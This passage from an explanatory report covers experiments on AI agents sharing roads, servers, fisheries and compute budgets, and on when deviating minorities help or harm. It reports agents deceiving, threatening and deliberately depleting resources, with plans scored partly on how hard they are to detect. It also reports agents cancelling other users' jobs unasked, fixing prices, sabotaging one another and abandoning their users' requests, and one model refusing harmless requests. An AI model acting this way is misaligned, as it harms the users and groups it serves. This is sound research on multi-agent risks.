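The evidence is strongest in the middle of the table, where there was no shared plan and drivers had found a tolerable arrangement by themselves. Both a few coordinated trips and a large group of selfish cars improved on that arrangement by about 1 per cent or less. At the good end of the table, only one road case started from a true optimum. It was a simulation with 22 vehicles, and the harm in it came from learning. None of the road studies measured what a selfish minority did to a large network running on an optimal plan, so the prediction that such a minority does little harm still rests on theory and simplified simulations.

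## When AI agents all choose alike, does a minority that chooses differently help?

A minority that chooses differently helps when the majority crowds onto one option, until the minority grows large enough to crowd the other one. Most of the evidence comes from a series of 2026 experiments by Ezaki and colleagues. Copies of the same AI model often respond to the same information in the same way, as if a bad planner had sent them all down one road. In most of these experiments, however, the agents had no assigned plan to follow or ignore. The minorities differed from the majority in the information they received or in the kind of decision-maker they were.

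### One warning and an empty road

In the road experiment mentioned earlier, 50 agents chose every day between two identical roads. A road carrying n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so the trip takes everyone 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 minutes if they all use the same road. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, with extended reasoning switched off. Each call included the rules, the agent's own road choices and travel times from the previous five days, and that day's traffic message. The agents chose simultaneously and could not communicate.

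The researchers compared four messages, with ten runs of 60 days for each.

| Message to all agents | Share choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 69% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The tip plus a warning that others may follow it | 4% | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents left the slow road each morning and crowded onto the other one. The tip alone happened to split them almost evenly. The warning added one sentence saying that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch. The agents then stayed off the emptier road, so it remained empty. In the run the researchers examined, 89 per cent of the agents' short explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though such explanations are only weak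 evidence of how a model reaches its choice.

With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent that left the crowded road alone would cut its trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4, the 69-minute saving mentioned earlier. The other 49 agents would also save a total of 69 minutes, because the 46 still on the crowded road would each gain 1.6 minutes and the three on the emptier road would each lose 1.6. The agent that switches would therefore help the others as much as itself, unlike a driver who abandons an optimal plan. Yet when the researchers extended the ten runs to 100 days, none of the groups escaped the crowding.

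### Bias and variance

Crowding adds to travel time in two ways, and a short calculation separates them. If a share p of the agents uses one road, the average travel time that day is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

Let f be the share that chooses the road that was emptier the day before. Since that road is one of the two, f equals either p or 1 − p, and its squared distance from one half is the same in both cases. Over many days, the average of a squared distance equals the square of the average distance plus the variance. The average travel time is therefore

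60 + 160 × [(average f − ½)² + variance of f].

The formula excludes days that follow an exact tie, because neither road was emptier the day before. It holds for any group of people, agents or both, because it follows from the travel times alone.

The squared term measures bias, meaning that the group responds too strongly in the same direction every day. The variance measures how much its response changes from day to day. Bias accounts for almost all of the roughly 34 minutes above the ideal after the warning, and for almost all the loss without any message. Without a message, the crowd switches roads every day, but its response is always the same because it always leaves the slow road. When the agents see yesterday's travel times, bias adds about six minutes and variance about five. With the bare tip, bias adds only 0.4 minutes and variance about four.

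If each of the 50 agents flipped a fair coin to choose a road, chance imbalances would add just 0.8 minutes. The agents can therefore use the roads well without outguessing one another, as long as they choose independently and without a common bias.

### Warning some of the agents

In the closest test of a deviating minority, Ezaki and colleagues used groups of 20 agents, giving some the tip and the warning and the rest the previous day's travel times. They ran each mixture three times. The middle columns of the table show the results expected if each kind of agent behaves in a mixed group as it does among its own kind, and if variance adds nothing.

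| Agents warned, out of 20 | Expected share on the previously emptier road | Expected travel time | Observed travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 66 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 53% | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 10 | 37% | 63 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 15 | 20% | 74 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 20 | 4% | 94 minutes | 95 minutes |

Agents that see yesterday's travel times overreact to them, and about 70 per cent choose the road that was emptier, 20 percentage points more than an even split. Only 4 per cent of warned agents choose that road, an error in the opposite direction that is more than twice as large. In a group of 20, replacing one unwarned agent with a warned one lowers the expected share on that road by about three points, so six warned agents, or 30 per cent of the group, bring it to one half. Each warned agent beyond six moves the group further from an even split, and because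 the loss grows with the square of that distance, each adds more loss than the one before.

Larger groups showed the same pattern. Among 50 agents, average travel time was 63.5 minutes when 12 were warned, 67 minutes when 25 were warned and 87 minutes when 44 were warned. The two-road example had a similar turning point when the plan sent every agent down the short road.

The observed times exceed the expected ones by about five minutes in every mixture except the fully warned group. This gap is close to the delay that variance adds for a group that sees only yesterday's travel times, so the warned minority probably removed the bias and left most of the daily swings. The researchers did not isolate the cause.

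Changing the message for every agent also helped, and using a minority was not clearly better. Giving the bare tip to all 50 agents produced an average of 64 minutes, about as good as the best mixture. The researchers also tried replacing everyone's warning with the previous day's travel times in the middle of a run. On the first day after the change, at least 96 per cent of the agents took the empty road and needed 94 to 100 minutes, but over the following weeks the average settled at 67 to 74 minutes.

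How strongly agents crowd onto one road also depends on the model. The warning raised the average travel time from about 85 minutes to 88 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 78 to 83 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both models had already done badly with the tip alone. Switching on reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini reduced the average under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road after the tip alone and averaged 92 minutes. More reasoning evidently doesn't reliably prevent crowding, since similar agents can reason their way to the same road.

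The format of the information agents receive also affects their behavior. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had identical agents play a repeated routing game on a Braess network. The agents came closer to equilibrium when they received a summary of past rounds instead of a full transcript, and when they learned how much better they could have done instead of only their payoff. They also switched routes less when they received less information about the other agents' choices.

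Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* that the same description format can have opposite effects on different models. Their agents moved around a circle after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents synchronized when the description was a numerical summary and never when it was a histogram, whereas Claude agents did the reverse when the interaction was strong. Two companies' agents could therefore form a majority and a minority just because their software describes the same traffic differently.

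### People among the agents

People playing the same road game did not crowd onto one road. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants in 12 groups of 20 and paid them a bonus for short travel times. Travel times averaged about 62 minutes whether a group saw the previous day's times or the tip and the warning. A group of 20 choosing roads by coin flip would have the same average.

Some participants, however, usually took the road that had been emptier and others usually avoided it, so they were not choosing at random. These habits lasted through the session but nearly cancelled out across the group, and participants took the previously emptier road 51 per cent of the time on average. The agents behaved almost identically to one another. After the warning, 98 out of 100 chose the previously emptier road on fewer than a tenth of the days.

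Another 240 people, in 24 groups, shared the roads with GPT-5.4-mini agents, and everybody received the tip and the warning. The participants knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many. The first and last rows of the table come from separate experiments.

| Agents / people | Agents' average | People's average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 20 | | 62 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 5 / 15 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
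| 10 / 10 | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 / 5 | 80 minutes | 44 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 20 / 0 | 96 minutes | | 96 minutes |

Five people among 15 agents cut the average trip from about 96 minutes to 71, which is close to the best they could do. If all 15 agents take one road, the best response is for all five people to take the other. The agents' trips then take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, for an average of 70. Acting in their own interest, the people took the road the agents avoided on 91 per cent of the days.

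The people travelled for 44 minutes and the agents for 80, a difference that the group average doesn't show. An agent that joined the five people would also have needed only 44 minutes. If such agents worked for paying clients, those clients would have slower trips because their agents all chose alike, while everyone else would have an emptier road.

When the agents were the minority, they did no visible harm. Five agents kept avoiding the recommended road, but the 15 people restored the balance by using it a little more often than before. A group can easily accommodate a few inflexible agents when most of the others adapt.

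The participants adapted without knowing the mix of agents and people. When a quarter of the players were agents, people's guesses averaged 63 per cent. One weakness of the experiment is that the groups that needed the most people filled up first, so the number of agents in a group was linked to when its participants arrived. Arrival time is still unlikely to explain the gap between 71 minutes and 61, because the gap is large and every group with 15 agents was less balanced than every group with fewer.

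### Nine jobs and two servers

The same problem arises with computing capacity. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A had broken down and then recovered, but the status report, two rounds old, still listed it as unavailable. The researchers fixed the early rounds so that nine agents had one last chance before the deadline. In that round, A could process six jobs and B two.

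All nine agents saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. They also knew that A could take six jobs once it was working and would not fail again. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Eight of the nine jobs could therefore succeed, for example with seven requests to A and two to B. Four of the five models tested (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) sent nearly every request to A, which completed six jobs and left B idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used both servers but sent too many requests to the small one and completed only 4.9 jobs on average.

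One deviator would have helped both itself and the group. An agent that chose A along with the other eight had a six-in-nine chance of success, whereas a lone agent on B was certain to succeed, and its move would have raised the total of completed jobs to seven. A second deviator would have raised the total to eight, a third would have left it unchanged, and each one after that would have lowered it by one. With six or more agents on B, the group would have completed fewer jobs than with none.

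The loss here arises because identical agents choose at the same moment, not because they are selfish. With seven agents on A and two on B, an agent on A succeeds with probability 6/7. If it moved to B, it would compete with two others for two places and succeed with probability 2/3, so it stays. The best allocation is therefore also an equilibrium, and selfish agents would reach it if they chose one after another and each saw the earlier requests.

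Identical agents could still do fairly well by choosing at random. If each picked A with a probability of about 74 per cent, the group would complete 7.4 jobs on average. Telling the agents that nine of them were competing did not lead them to choose this way. Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time. GPT-6 Luna chose A more often under one layout of the status report and less often under another.

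A minority that chooses differently can help only when demand exceeds what the favourite server can handle in time. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round before the deadline, Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every first request to server A, and the group completed every job.

### A different number for each agent

Ezaki and colleagues then created differences between the agents by showing each one a random number between 0 and 1, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table gives the average number of completed jobs over 24 groups.

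| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Agents in a group saw either the same number or different numbers. Both versions used the same 24 numbers and showed each one to nine agents, so the individual prompts were identical and only the grouping changed. With GPT-6.1 Sol, agents chose server A about equally often in both versions (160 times out of 216 when they shared a number and 158 when they did not), but the groups with different numbers completed two more jobs.

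GPT-6.1 Sol tended to choose B, the smaller server, when its number was high. In a related test, none of the 150 agents with numbers below 0.7 chose B, but 44 of the 66 with higher numbers did. When nine agents have different numbers, a few usually have high ones, so a minority chooses B. Agents that share a number mostly make the same choice, and in seven of the 24 groups that shared one, most agents crowded onto B.

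The method failed with the other models. GPT-6 Luna's small gain could be chance, and Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5 only with different numbers and with no numbers, and it refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

Distinct inputs also have to differ in the part the model uses. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. The target was for one third of the group to take part, and the loss was the squared distance from that target. Each prompt could include an identifier, a long code like those software uses to label records.

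GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had a different random identifier, groups did about as well as if the agents had chosen independently. When all the agents shared one identifier, about 90 per cent of groups were unanimous, and the loss was 3.5 to 3.8 times what independent choices would give. The average participation rate stayed about right, so the extra loss came from variance in participation.

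Identifiers that began with their creation time biased the agents' choices. Each agent had its own identifier, but the leading digits were the same and made all the numbers low, so well over 90 per cent of the agents took part. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly. With a shared identifier, 61 per cent of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69 per cent of Gemini groups were still unanimous.

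A minority that runs on another company's model may still make the same choices as the majority. Given the same identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice in 91 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with the 53 per cent expected if they chose independently. The researchers did not test groups that mixed these models.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) did pair different models, but in a simpler task. The task rewarded two players for giving different answers to an open question, such as naming a city. Two copies of one model still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for two people. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did, but more often than people. Models gave different answers more often when they first wrote a long list of answers and then picked one at random.

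Agents that try to predict each other can do worse than agents that choose at random. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly requested a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent, while random requests at a rate matched to the capacity would have overloaded it in 26 to 31 per cent. The study is small and does not control for other differences between the larger and smaller models, but both groups did clearly worse than chance.

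### Assigning only some of the agents

In one test in the server experiment, a plan covered part of the group. Ezaki and colleagues gave every agent a private random number and told those with a number below 0.22, about two in nine, to choose server B. The others could choose freely.

The result depended on what the free agents did. With Claude Haiku 5.5, completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.33 because a few agents now used B while most stayed on A. With GPT-6 Luna, they fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the free agents also went to B, leaving places on A unused. A planner who assigns a minority has to anticipate how the rest will respond, as in Stackelberg routing, and language-model agents can respond differently when the prompt changes.

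In a later test, the agents were also told that nine of them were competing, and an added rule sent every agent with a higher number to A.

| Model | No rule | Rule for the agents sent to B | Rule for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 7.38 | 7.46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7.12 | 7.67 | 7.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.38 | 7.46 | 7.46 |

This time the partial rule helped GPT-6 Luna too. Even if every agent had followed the full rule, they would have completed only 7.46 jobs on average, because random numbers sometimes send too many or too few agents to B. A coordinator that assigned each job to a particular server could get all eight done.

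These tests do not show what happens when agents disobey, because nearly every agent that the rule sent to B went there, and the partial rule let the free agents choose for themselves. Paliskara and colleagues compared the two extremes in their shared workplaces, a single coordinator acting for all users and a team with a separate agent for each user. The coordinator achieved better group results in every setting, and when it acted as a personal assistant, it fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often. But no published experiment appears to have assigned language-model agents an allocation and then varied the share that follows it.

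## How much damage can a few uncooperative AI agents do?

One uncooperative agent in a group of four can exhaust a shared resource within a few rounds. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this using GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each round, the agents discuss how much to take, and then each takes its share. A run lasts 12 rounds unless the resource runs out first.

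Three of the agents behaved normally, and the fourth followed one of six strategies:

- Greedy exploitation: it takes more than its fair share.
- Strategic deception: it promises to cooperate and then doesn't.
- Threat: it takes a large amount and warns that it will take everything if anyone objects.
- Punishment: it cooperates until another agent exceeds a limit, then retaliates even at a cost to itself.
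- First-mover advantage: it takes a lot early, so the others have to make do with the rest.
- Panic buying: it takes a lot early because it fears that the others will.

The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted, with the last column averaged over the six strategies.

| Model | Four cooperative agents | One of the four uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 |
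| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the two GPT models reliably kept the resource from running out when all four agents cooperated. The other models sometimes or always exhausted it even without a defector, and Mistral 7B did so in the first round with or without one. These results therefore show a minority breaking a working arrangement mainly for the GPT models and, to a lesser extent, for the larger Llama model.

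In the fishery, the greedy and first-mover strategies depleted the fish stock fastest. Threats and panic buying took longer, and deception took longer still. Punishment did the least damage because a punishing agent retaliates only after another agent has taken too much.

### Why a lake is not a road

On two parallel roads, a few agents that leave an optimal plan do little harm, because the harm grows with the square of their number. A stock that must renew itself behaves differently, as a small example with made-up numbers shows.

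Suppose four agents fish once a month in a lake that holds at most 100 fish. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to 100. If each agent catches 10 fish, 60 remain and the lake is full again a month later. Together, the agents could catch up to 50 fish a month indefinitely, since the remaining 50 would double to 100.

Now one agent starts catching 25 fish a month. The group's catch rises to 55, just five more than the lake can replace. The lake holds 90 fish at the start of the second month, 70 at the start of the third and 30 at the start of the fourth, when the agents catch them all. With S fish at the start of a month and a total catch of C, the next month starts with

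min(100, 2(S − C))

fish. Each fish missing this month therefore means two missing next month, in addition to the effect of any new overfishing. Even a catch of 51 instead of 50 would empty the lake in the sixth month and cut the year's total from 600 fish to 293.

| Agents catching 25 instead of 10 | Attempted catch per month | Lake empty in | Fish caught in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | never | 480 |
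| 1 | 55 | month 4 | 195 |
| 2 | 70 | month 2 | 130 |
| 3 | 85 | month 2 | 115 |
| 4 | 100 | month 1 | 100 |

The group loses 285 fish to the first greedy agent and another 95 to the other three combined. On the two roads, by contrast, the first deviator does the least harm. The lake also has a safe zone that the roads lack. If one agent caught 20 fish instead of 10, the total would be 50 and nobody would lose anything.

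The damage can also outlast the behavior that caused it. If the greedy agent goes back to 10 fish after one month, the lake refills. If it waits until after the second month, only 70 fish are left, and the original plan of 40 a month empties the lake by the fifth month. To save the fish, the agents would have to catch less than they had agreed. On a road, by contrast, the extra delay disappears when the selfish driver returns to the assigned route.

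Many resources that AI agents share differ from the lake. A server regains its full capacity each round, so overuse in one round doesn't reduce what is available in the next. A fixed computing budget can run out, but it doesn't grow, so an agent that uses more than its share takes from the others without reducing the total. The routing results are least reliable for resources whose future supply depends on how much is left.

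### Defection often does not pay

Emptying the lake is a poor strategy even for a selfish agent. The greedy agent catches at most 100 fish before they run out, compared with 120 in a year of cooperation. If it took 20 a month while the others kept to 10, it would catch at least 240 that year, so it would have a reason to keep the fish from running out until the final month.

The GovSim results suggest that the uncooperative agents often lost out too. With GPT-4.1-mini, agents collected 120 units each in fully cooperative groups, but an average of 47.7 in groups with an uncooperative agent. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.3 for inequality within these groups, which in a group of four means that no agent had more than 55 per cent of the total, or about 105 units. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 99 units for GPT-5-mini. For Llama 3.1 405B the maximum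 is 75, compared with 58 under cooperation, so uncooperative agents may have gained there. These figures are rough because they combine averages over six quite different strategies.

An agent that destroys a resource it would have profited from is harder to plan around than a selfish one.

### Five agents on one server

A single agent that ignores the plan can do serious damage even when the shared resource renews every round, if the penalty for overloading it is steep. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round. The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech. Each could request between 2 and 8 units per round and did better work with more power.

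If the requests add up to 20 units or less, every agent gets what it asked for. If the total X is higher, the server multiplies every request by (20/X)², so it hands out only 400/X units and wastes part of its capacity. The next table applies this rule to a group in which some agents request 8 units and the others request 4, an equal share.

| Agents requesting 8 | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets | Total used |
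|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | | 10.0 |

As in the lake, the first deviator does the most harm, reducing the group's computing power by a sixth. The best total is exactly the point where the penalty begins. Beyond it, each extra unit requested initially wastes about one unit.

Under this rule, an agent gets the most power by requesting 8 units, whatever the others do. If all five do this, each receives 2 units, half of what it would get from an equal split. Agents that refuse to cut their requests are therefore selfish in the usual sense, unlike the agent that empties the lake.

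Huang and colleagues compared three sets of instructions over five rounds, with three runs of each. The first ranked the agent's own work above avoiding an overload, the second reversed that order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. After each round, the agents learned how much the server had cut their allocations.

Agents wasted less power under both the reversed and the unranked instructions than under the self-first ones, but neither stopped the overloading. Some agents consistently refused to lower their requests and counted on the others to do so. The others can make up for one such agent, because if it requests 8 units and they each cut their requests to 3, the total is exactly 20. They cannot make up for two, because two requests of 8 and three requests of 2, the minimum, add up to 22.

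Huang and colleagues conclude that such systems may need stronger coordination or hard limits instead of better prompts. In this example, a limit of 4 units per agent would prevent every overload, at least if all agents need the same amount. The experiment is small, but the incentive to request too much follows from the rule and does not depend on the model.

### When each agent has its own user

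An agent can disrupt a group just by working for one person. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in 77 scenarios across four environments, without instructing any agent to defect. In the main comparison between separate agents and a single coordinator, the separate agents could exchange messages.

One environment was the shared computing budget described earlier. In another, four users each wanted a software change merged before a release deadline, but there was not enough testing capacity for all four. The third was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the routine patients they displaced. In the fourth, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips.

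| Result with Claude Opus 5 / Claude Sonnet 5 | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| Software release: value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% / 65% | 84% / 74% |

With the computing budget, separate agents that could not exchange messages achieved only 7 and 2 per cent of the best possible result. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages than with them, though they could still read shared patient notes. More communication does not help if nobody acts on it. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed an urgent patient whose details had arrived in several separate calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the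 end.

The gaps measure the loss from dividing the work among agents, and uncooperative behavior is only part of that loss. The clearest uncooperative acts involved the computing budget, where agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen agents did this an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never.

Runs with such interference usually achieved more than runs of the same scenario without it. This fits the pattern on badly planned roads. The budget could not cover every job and nobody was setting priorities, so an agent that cancelled a less important job could free money for a more important one. The comparison doesn't prove that interference helped, because more active agents would probably both interfere more and finish more work. The users whose jobs were cancelled had not agreed to it.

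### Which fixes worked where

The right fix depended on why the separate agents were doing badly. With the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Claude teams with a leader beat teams without one at every size. When the leader had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

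For the software release, knowing the priorities mattered more than having a leader. Teams achieved 97 per cent of the best possible value when the leader and all the agents knew the order of importance of the changes and the leader dropped the last one from the list. Without a leader, Opus 5 agents did about as well if they knew the order, but Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told to drop the last change.

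In the clinic, instructions alone were enough. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, use information from other callers such as relatives, and book the appointment before ending the call. The success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent with Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 per cent with Sonnet 5, higher than the coordinator's in both cases. Instructions probably worked better here than on Huang and colleagues' server because following them meant doing more for the agent's own patient rather than giving something up.

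The personal assistants had a different problem. One user in each group made a special request. The agent that placed the order nearly always received this request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading it. Allowing only a leader to place the order therefore made no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of previously failed runs with Opus 5 and 62 per cent with Sonnet 5, compared with 46 and 30 per cent for trying again. Rules against overriding other users helped somewhat, but the agents continued to override them.

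Clear responsibility also helps when all the agents work for the same client. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in teams check for safety problems less often than single agents, and more often ignore problems or treat them as someone else's responsibility. Appointing one agent as safety lead reliably fixed this, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but mutual criticism and group chats did not.

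### Agents told to defect and agents that choose to

One objection to the GovSim experiment is that agents told to be uncooperative reveal little about agents that choose to be. The instructions went beyond selfishness, since the greedy agent's goals included depleting the area as quickly as possible. Kulshreshtha and colleagues also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write five plans for the uncooperative agent. The model discarded plans that broke the rules and scored the rest on criteria such as gain, persuasiveness and how hard they would be to detect. It then revised the winning plan after every round.

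Much of the damage comes from this preparation. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combined survival, catch, inequality and overuse into a health score, on which a cooperative GPT-4.1-mini group scores 100. A defector with a single unscreened plan lowered the score to 51, and one with the full procedure lowered it to 16. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a well-prepared saboteur can do than of how often ordinary agents will defect or how much harm they will do.

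The objection matters less for the effect of a given action. A catch of 25 fish depletes the lake by the same amount whether the agent is following orders, acting out of greed or misunderstanding the rules. The weaker models in GovSim overused the resource without being told to.

In other experiments, agents were uncooperative without being told to sabotage anything. Agents on Huang and colleagues' server kept overloading it even when their instructions made avoiding this the top priority. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiment, the agents that cancelled other users' jobs were only trying to serve their own users.

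Agents that defect without being told to do not always reduce the group's total. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents, A, B and C, each tried to minimize their own spending while sharing a processor that was cheap for 20 hours. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B. When C then moved A ahead of B, A and C finished their jobs and B could not.

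Huang and colleagues count this as a failure because two agents monopolized the cheap hours. The alliance was unfair to B, but it raised the number of finished jobs from zero to two because the original queue was a bad plan. Under that queue, all three agents would have completed their first stage, leaving two cheap hours, and none could then have afforded the second stage at the higher price.

How often agents work against each other without being told to also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. But a discussion post about that research, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, describes better coordination in the newer model Mythos 5. Several Mythos 5 agents with conflicting goals for one codebase organized a tournament to see whose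 version performed best. The losers kept the agreement by giving up control of the code and abandoning what their own users had asked them to do.

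## Does the answer change when the agents differ from one another?

Differences between agents mostly change how large the effect is and who bears it, though in some cases they reverse its direction. Routing theory usually assumes many agents that each use very little capacity, choose independently, and value time equally. AI agents can violate all of these assumptions. Thousands may run the same model, one company may own many of them, and some use far more capacity than others.

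### Ten agents that deviate together

Suppose the 100 vehicles follow the best plan for the two roads, with 60 on the short road and 40 on the long one. Ten of those 40 are unreliable, and each has a 10 per cent chance of switching to the short road on any day. On average, one vehicle switches per day. If k vehicles switch, the group loses k²/2 minutes. The average loss therefore depends on the average of k², which equals the square of k's average plus k's variance.

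If the ten decide independently, the variance is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and the average loss is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 minutes. If they are copies that always make the same choice, all ten switch on one day in ten and none on the other days. The variance is then 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 and the average loss is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 minutes, over five times as much with the same average number of departures.

Whether agents act together matters much less when they leave a bad plan. If the planner has sent everyone down the short road, s departures save 40s − s²/2 minutes. The same ten agents then save an average of 39 minutes a day if they act independently and 35 if they act together.

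The effect is different again for a server that fails above a fixed limit. Suppose it has room for three unplanned requests, and each of ten agents has a 10 per cent chance of making one on a given day. Independent agents overload the server on 1.3 per cent of days, and identical agents on 10 per cent. With no spare room, independent agents overload it on 65 per cent of days. Identical agents still overload it on only 10 per cent of days, but they exceed the limit by ten requests each time.

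### How alike are copies of one model?

Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance" because they often act alike where people would do many different things. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. In another test, agents had to work together and each create something impressive. Although they could talk to each other, over half built one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

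The agents' similarity caused problems when resources were limited. Agents managing jobs for a system with limited bandwidth, and with no other way to coordinate, wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all lose if everyone defects, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once.

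Similar agents can also cooperate easily, which is not always good for others. In a simulated market, three to eight agents sold goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they matched each other's public prices to the penny.

Agents that share a model can still have different goals. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies assumed that the others were obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work. With the newer model Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

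Most of these striking examples lack a human comparison group or a measured rate. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

A shared tendency can also cause problems without correlating the agents' choices. Mori and Johnson gave three agents the same personality and let them compete for one place. Optimistic agents overloaded it in 89 per cent of rounds and cautious ones in 25 per cent, while random requests at the right rate would have done so in 26 per cent. The optimists' choices were nearly uncorrelated from round to round. They overloaded the place because they asked too often, and making them more independent would not have helped. Three agents that each independently make a request 90 per cent of the time would overload the place in 97 per cent of rounds.

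### Seven small models and one ratio

Neil Johnson's *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* tests whether a more varied population does better. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource with room for one to six of them. The agents ran on small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each.

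Each model read the numbers of requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Outside software turned the prediction into a probability q that there would be room. The agent then requested access with probability

dq + (1 − d)(1 − q),

where d is its disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows the forecast and one with d = 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication, calculating the first two mathematically and simulating the others in 20 runs of 500 rounds.

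| Level | Population | Overload when the resource is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical agents | Lowest |
| 2 | Identical agents that learn by adjusting d | Highest |
| 3 | Different models, no learning | In between |
| 4 | Different models that learn | High |
| 5 | Different models that learn and form groups | High, but lower than level 4 |

The ranking changed when capacity was about half the number of agents, and this ratio was about the same with 11 and 15 agents. When capacity was more than about 0.6 times the number of agents, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded the resource.

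Johnson explains the role of groups with the arithmetic from the ten-vehicle example. The variance of demand grows with the sum of the squared sizes of the blocks that act together. Seven agents in one herd give 7² = 49. At level 5, they usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. Smaller blocks help when room is scarce. With 15 agents, forming groups cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.4 but raised it by 8.9 points at a ratio of 0.67.

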